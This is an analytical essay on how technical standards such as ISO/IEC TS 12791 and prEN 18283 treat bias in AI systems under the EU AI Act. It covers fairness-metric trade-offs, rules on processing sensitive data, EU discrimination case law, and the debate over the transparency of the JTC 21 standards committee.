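TS 12791 builds on TR 24027 and focuses on treating bias. ISO and IEC prepared it in collaboration with JTC 21. The final draft, which ISO/IEC put to a vote in June 2024, has the same section headings as the edition published in October. The process begins before development, when an organisation identifies the people the system could affect, including those who never use it. The organisation also documents its requirements on bias and sets acceptance criteria, such as a maximum false positive rate.

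Static tests examine the data for each at-risk group, for instance to check whether missing values are evenly distributed. Dynamic tests run the model and then the whole system to compare how correct the results are for different groups. The tests include extreme inputs from each at-risk group, such as a CV with a 40-year career. After release, the organisation has to make sure that its measures against bias still work and have criteria for when to repeat the tests.

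The final draft also lists techniques that would fit sections 10 and 11 of the bias standard:

- Up-sampling gives more weight to groups with few records.
- A dual objective makes the model improve a chosen bias measure during training as well as reduce its errors.
- In adversarial training, a second model tries to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions, and training continues until it no longer can.
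- Decoupled classifiers are separate models for different groups.

Some of these techniques raise their own legal questions. For example, a separate model for each ethnic group would need data on ethnic origin and would treat applicants differently because of it.

Like ISO/IEC 5259, TS 12791 leaves the most difficult decision to the organisation. The final draft requires the organisation to use quantitative acceptance criteria for outputs and to justify them, but lets it set the tolerances. The law is only one possible source of the organisation's requirements on bias, alongside customer expectations and internal goals.

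The specification also covers only classification and regression, meaning systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number. A tool that writes a summary of each CV is outside this scope, although the final draft briefly mentions tests for generative AI.

CEN and CENELEC have adopted both documents, the report as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* and the specification as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791:2024*. *Standardised bias?* points out that a technical specification is not a standard, so adopting this one does not fill the gap that prEN 18283 is meant to fill.

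### Using sensitive data to find bias

To test for bias against a group, a provider needs to know or estimate who belongs to it. If the training data do not identify the members of an at-risk group but other available data do, the final draft of TS 12791 requires the organisation to supply that information separately for the tests. The draft's example is a credit-rating system whose developers exclude gender from the training data but keep it for testing.

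European providers cannot apply this rule to every group in the same way. Gender and age are ordinary personal data, but ethnic origin is one of the special categories of data that EU data protection law generally forbids processing. A note in the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lists the others: political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data for identification, health, and sex life or sexual orientation.

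Article 10(5) of the original AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems an exception. They could process special categories as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias under Article 10(2)(f) and (g), if they met all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation.
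- Only authorised people, bound by confidentiality, have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data were not enough.

The first condition is hard to apply even to the postcode example. Suppose census figures show that minorities make up 65% of people in the north and 6.5% elsewhere, and that their shares among the applicants are roughly the same. The tool selects 23 people from the north and 308 from other areas. Without asking anyone about ethnic origin, the provider could estimate that about 15 of those selected from the north and 20 of those from other areas belong to minorities, a total of 35.

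The estimate is right only because the tool treats minority and other applicants within each area alike. If it also marked down applicants from certain schools, an estimate based on census figures could miss part of the disparity. Whether other data are effective therefore depends on how precise the estimate has to be, which the Act does not specify.

In June 2025, Davenport said that Article 10(5) was "not being standardised currently" for two reasons. The paragraph is a conditional permission, not a requirement, and the committee lacked prior art and specific knowledge, especially on how to standardise "cannot be effectively fulfilled" and "strictly necessary". He said that help would be welcome.

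The first reason holds for a provider that never uses special categories of personal data, since it has no conditions to meet, but the conditions bind any provider that does use them. The lack of prior art mainly affects the conditions about necessity. A standard could specify pseudonymisation, access control and deletion, which are routine in information security, without defining "strictly necessary".

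In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed replacing the data-processing permission in Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which would cover providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies responded by recommending that such processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

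The regulation the European Union adopted in July 2026 deletes Article 10(5). Article 4a(1) now permits providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of personal data, under the same six conditions. Article 4a(2) extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They too may use such data only where strictly necessary and under all the same conditions, and only to address biases of the kind described in Article 10(2)(f). Article 4a(2) does not oblige them to look for such biases.

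According to Recital 9, the reason for the extension is that a deployer's actions can also cause harmful bias. An employer that met the conditions could now, for example, use data on ethnic origin to check whether its own settings in a recruitment tool disadvantage minority applicants. The recital also states that providers of high-risk systems should be able to use the permission while they prepare to comply, before Article 10 applies to them.

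Both phrases that troubled the convenor are in Article 4a and now affect many more organisations. The published scope of prEN 18283:2026 does not mention special categories of personal data, so providers will probably have to justify using such data case by case, even after the standard is finished.

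## Whether bias can be standardised

A provider that knows which group each applicant belongs to can compare the groups, but must still decide which comparison matters. Critics doubt that a standard can settle this, because fairness measures conflict, EU discrimination law has no general threshold, and private organisations arguably should not make such decisions.

### Measures that conflict

The mathematical argument has three premises:

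1. There are good reasons to want several kinds of equality from a recruitment tool. Suitable applicants should have the same chance in every group, so should unsuitable ones, and a selection should be equally reliable whoever the applicant is.
2. If the groups contain different shares of suitable people, an imperfect tool cannot provide all of these at once.
3. Choosing between them means deciding who bears the errors, and technical knowledge alone cannot settle that.

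If all three are true, no standard can define an unbiased tool in purely technical terms.

An example with two groups of 100 applicants shows why the second premise holds. The tool finds 80% of the suitable people in each group, and 80% of those it selects are suitable:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 50 | 20 |
| Unsuitable | 50 | 80 |
| Suitable and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable and selected | 10 | 4 |
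| Share of suitable people selected | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An unsuitable applicant in group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one in group B. The provider could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by selecting 16 unsuitable applicants from that group instead of 4. But then only 16 of the 32 applicants selected in group B would be suitable, so precision would fall to 50%.

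The general relationship is:

false positive rate = s ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × share of suitable people selected

Here s is the share of people in the group who are suitable. If the tool has the same precision for two groups and selects the same share of the suitable people in each, its false positive rates can be equal only if s is the same in both groups or the tool never selects an unsuitable person. More data can reduce such errors, but the conflict remains as long as the tool makes any.

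Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), after a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people. The developer replied that its scores were about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

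Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. The first is that a score of 80% means an 80% probability of being suitable in every group. The second is that people who turn out to be suitable have the same average score in every group, and the third is that people who turn out to be unsuitable do too. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal shares of suitable people or prediction is perfect.

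### Could two providers conform with opposite choices?

The best reply is that, even though the mathematics is correct, a standard can require each provider to choose a measure, justify it and document the results, without prescribing the measure. A companion draft, apparently the one on risk management, takes this approach to risk. According to BSI, it requires objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The scope of prEN 18283:2026 published by DIN does not indicate how much choice providers will have.

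Suppose the provider in the example does not change its tool. It states in its documentation that suitable applicants in both groups have the same chance of an interview, which is what matters most to those applicants. The tool fills 70 interview places, 50 from group A and 20 from group B.

A competitor with the same data wants equal selection rates, so it raises the cut-off score for group A and lowers it for group B until each group gets 35 places. If 32 of those selected in group A and 18 of those selected in group B are suitable, a suitable applicant now has a 64% chance of being selected in group A and a 90% chance in group B. The competitor justifies this by arguing that past managers underrated group B, so the labels understate how many of its members are suitable.

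Both companies could conform to a rule that only required them to make a choice, give a reason for it and keep a record. The standard would then settle very little, because an applicant's chances would depend on which product the employer bought.

This weakens the reply but does not refute it. The two companies disagree partly about whether the labels are reliable, which is a factual question, and a standard could require evidence on it. For example, independent assessors could rate a sample of applicants from both groups without seeing the old labels. If they found 20 suitable people per 100 in group B, the competitor would lose its justification, but if they found 45, the first provider's equal chances would not be real. A standard could also require every provider to report its results on the measures it did not choose, so that employers could see the trade-off.

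A standard may need some such requirements to be cited in the Official Journal. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it would assess the AI standards against a checklist it had agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A requirement to choose a measure and explain the choice would hardly meet those criteria, but a list of acceptable reasons, each with the evidence it needs, might.

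The checklist also calls for requirements on the product, not on the company's competence or resources. A duty to justify choices fits this criterion poorly. But the Commission has since cited a quality management standard, which is almost entirely about the company, so the criterion is evidently not absolute.

### Discrimination law without a threshold

If the groups are men and women, the competitor's separate cut-offs also raise a legal question. In *Badeck* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that gave posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified candidates of the other sex. Separate cut-offs could therefore be lawful for inviting qualified applicants to interview but unlawful for deciding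 whom to hire.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell make the wider argument in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). Whether a disparity amounts to indirect discrimination depends on which people the court compares, how large the disadvantage is and whether the employer can justify it. Courts decide these points on the facts of each case. A standard has to set its rules in advance, for employers and jobs its drafters have never seen, so a general threshold cannot replace the legal test.

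In the example, the size of the gap depends on which applicants are compared. The original tool selects 50% of all applicants in group A and 20% in group B, so a court that compared everyone who applied would see a gap of 30 percentage points. If the court compared only suitable applicants, it would see no gap, because the tool selects 80% of them in each group. This second comparison is fair only if the employer's idea of suitability is fair.

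EU law also sets no fixed size for a disparity that indicates discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that only employees with two years' service could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court thought this gap did not on its face show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller disparity could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. In the United States, federal guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact, though this is only a rule of thumb.

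Whether a rule that excludes more women than men is justified depends on the job. In *Kalliri* (2017), a Greek police school required all candidates to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The Court accepted that police work can demand physical fitness, but said that not all of it does and that fitness tests would be a less harmful way to select candidates. A bias measure can show how many women the height rule excludes, but not whether the police need the rule.

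The reply is that a threshold can trigger an investigation without deciding its outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell themselves propose conditional demographic disparity as a common statistical starting point for courts and companies. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the selected ones. In the example, group B makes up 80 of the 130 people rejected (62%) and 20 of the 70 selected (29%). The calculation is then repeated among applicants who share a relevant attribute, such as a licence that the employer requires. If the gap disappears, the licence accounts for it, and the next question is whether the job requires one.

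Setting thresholds is feasible. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes a fairness standard, apparently from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, that begins with a questionnaire on bias risk and then sets thresholds for identifying unfair bias. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's lack of specific fairness metrics a critical gap and proposes quantified criteria. European providers could use such figures to decide when to look more closely, but a result below the threshold would not prove that the tool was lawful.

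### The presumption of conformity in a discrimination claim

If a rejected applicant from group B sues an employer whose recruitment tool follows a cited bias standard, the presumption of conformity still covers only the provider's duties under the AI Act. A market surveillance authority can also rebut that presumption with evidence.

The applicant's claim is usually against the employer and rests on the EU's equality directives and the national laws that implement them. Recital 9 of the original AI Act states that the Act does not affect existing rights and remedies. A judge therefore cannot dismiss the claim simply because the tool conforms to Article 10.

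Under the directives, the applicant has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to prove that there was none. The records that a bias standard requires could help either side. The selection rates of 50% and 20% might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. If the records also showed that the provider had tested less harmful alternatives and found that they did not work, the employer could use them to argue that the tool was an appropriate and necessary means of finding suitable staff.

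The applicant may never see those records. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence of discrimination. If a standard required providers to give employers test results for each group, the employer would at least have something to disclose.

### Private bodies and public choices

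The argument about legitimacy does not depend on how well anyone can measure bias. Christine Galvagna made an early version of it in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Galvagna argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

One objection to standardising bias is that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), and AI standards involve political as well as technical choices. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry in September 2025, refers to "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. On this view, if people should be able to see and influence how such choices become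 law, private committees with confidential drafts are the wrong place to make them.

*Standardised bias?*, a July 2025 opinion piece by the legal scholars Peter Davis and Rebecca Schmidt, describes two dilemmas in standardising bias. The first is that a standard may be too vague to guide providers or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. The second is that CEN and CENELEC can either answer the open questions themselves, for which they arguably lack legitimacy, or seek consensus among groups with diverging interests, which may be impossible.

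Davis and Schmidt acknowledge that the European bodies have one advantage over ISO, because their decisions are guided by EU fundamental rights and don't require worldwide agreement. They also concede that criticising lawmakers for delegating these questions is easier than finding a better solution within the system the EU has chosen.

The first dilemma is probably less severe than it looks, because a standard can set strict rules for what a provider measures and reports while letting the acceptable result depend on the circumstances. The second dilemma is harder to resolve, because even a list of acceptable reasons for choosing a measure is a judgement about fairness.

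### The complaint against the Commission

Euronews reported in January 2025 that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, had tried to establish who was making these judgements and had counted 143 participants in JTC 21. Companies accounted for 54 and consultancies for 24, together 55% of the total, while civil society accounted for 9%. Microsoft and IBM each had four representatives.

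In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, make consultants disclose their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It based these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Under those rules, according to an earlier Ombudsman inquiry, agendas and minutes should be available in a public register.

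The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity driven by the market and consensus. Its own task is to monitor the process and assess the result. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. Parliament and the member states can object to a standard even after it has been cited.

The Commission also argued that its expert-group rules would not work for standards. Experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that build AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but not a reason to keep affiliations secret, since a company's engineers can take part while disclosing their employer.

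The Commission argued that the ruling on public access covers only cited standards, not minutes or drafts, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

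On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration in case 1974/2025. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her news item two days later led with that request in its headline, rather than with the finding of no maladministration.

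The decision clears the Commission, whose conduct was the subject of the inquiry, but does not settle whether private bodies should make choices about fairness. The Commission's review is also weakest on this point, because the Commission can check a draft against Article 10, but Article 10 does not specify whether equal selection rates matter more than equal chances for suitable applicants.

### Who takes part in JTC 21

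The committee has made real efforts to include other voices. Trade unions and small businesses initiated an inclusiveness group, which has existed since January 2023 and is chaired by a representative of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) lists public webinars and performance indicators for the working groups among the group's aims. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, including the one that drafts the two data standards. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, also takes part.

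In spring 2025, the committee surveyed its members and observers, and 146 of the 195 eligible participants (75%) responded. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Yet months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still the majority.

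The two statements may reflect different ways of counting. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultancies with companies, whereas some consultants may have called themselves independent in the survey. ETUC also warns that the survey may not be representative. "More than half" of the 146 respondents could be as few as 74 people. If it was 74, and all 49 people who did not respond worked in industry, the non-industry share would be only 38%. The survey therefore does not establish who is in the majority. A headcount also does not measure influence over the text. A company that pays an engineer to attend every meeting is likely to have more influence than a charity whose expert can come twice a year.

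People outside the committee can respond to a draft during the public enquiry. National bodies had 12 weeks to vote and comment on the quality management draft, and Smith notes that the 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 could comment too. The draft failed that vote, which shows that an enquiry can stop a text. But the public sees a draft only after the working group has made most of its choices. If CEN and CENELEC then skip the formal vote, as the October 2025 measures allow, an equality body's objection to a bias measure may have to wait for the next edition, when providers have already built products around that measure.

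The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standardisation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal's publication on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank for open technology. The current regulation already requires the standards bodies to facilitate the participation of consumers, workers and small companies, so the new one could also require them to publish affiliations and minutes.

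The best defence of the committee is that, without a standard, each provider would choose its own measure of bias, with no public enquiry and no seat for a trade union or an equality body. The other alternative is for the Commission to write common specifications, which would put a public institution in charge, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so.
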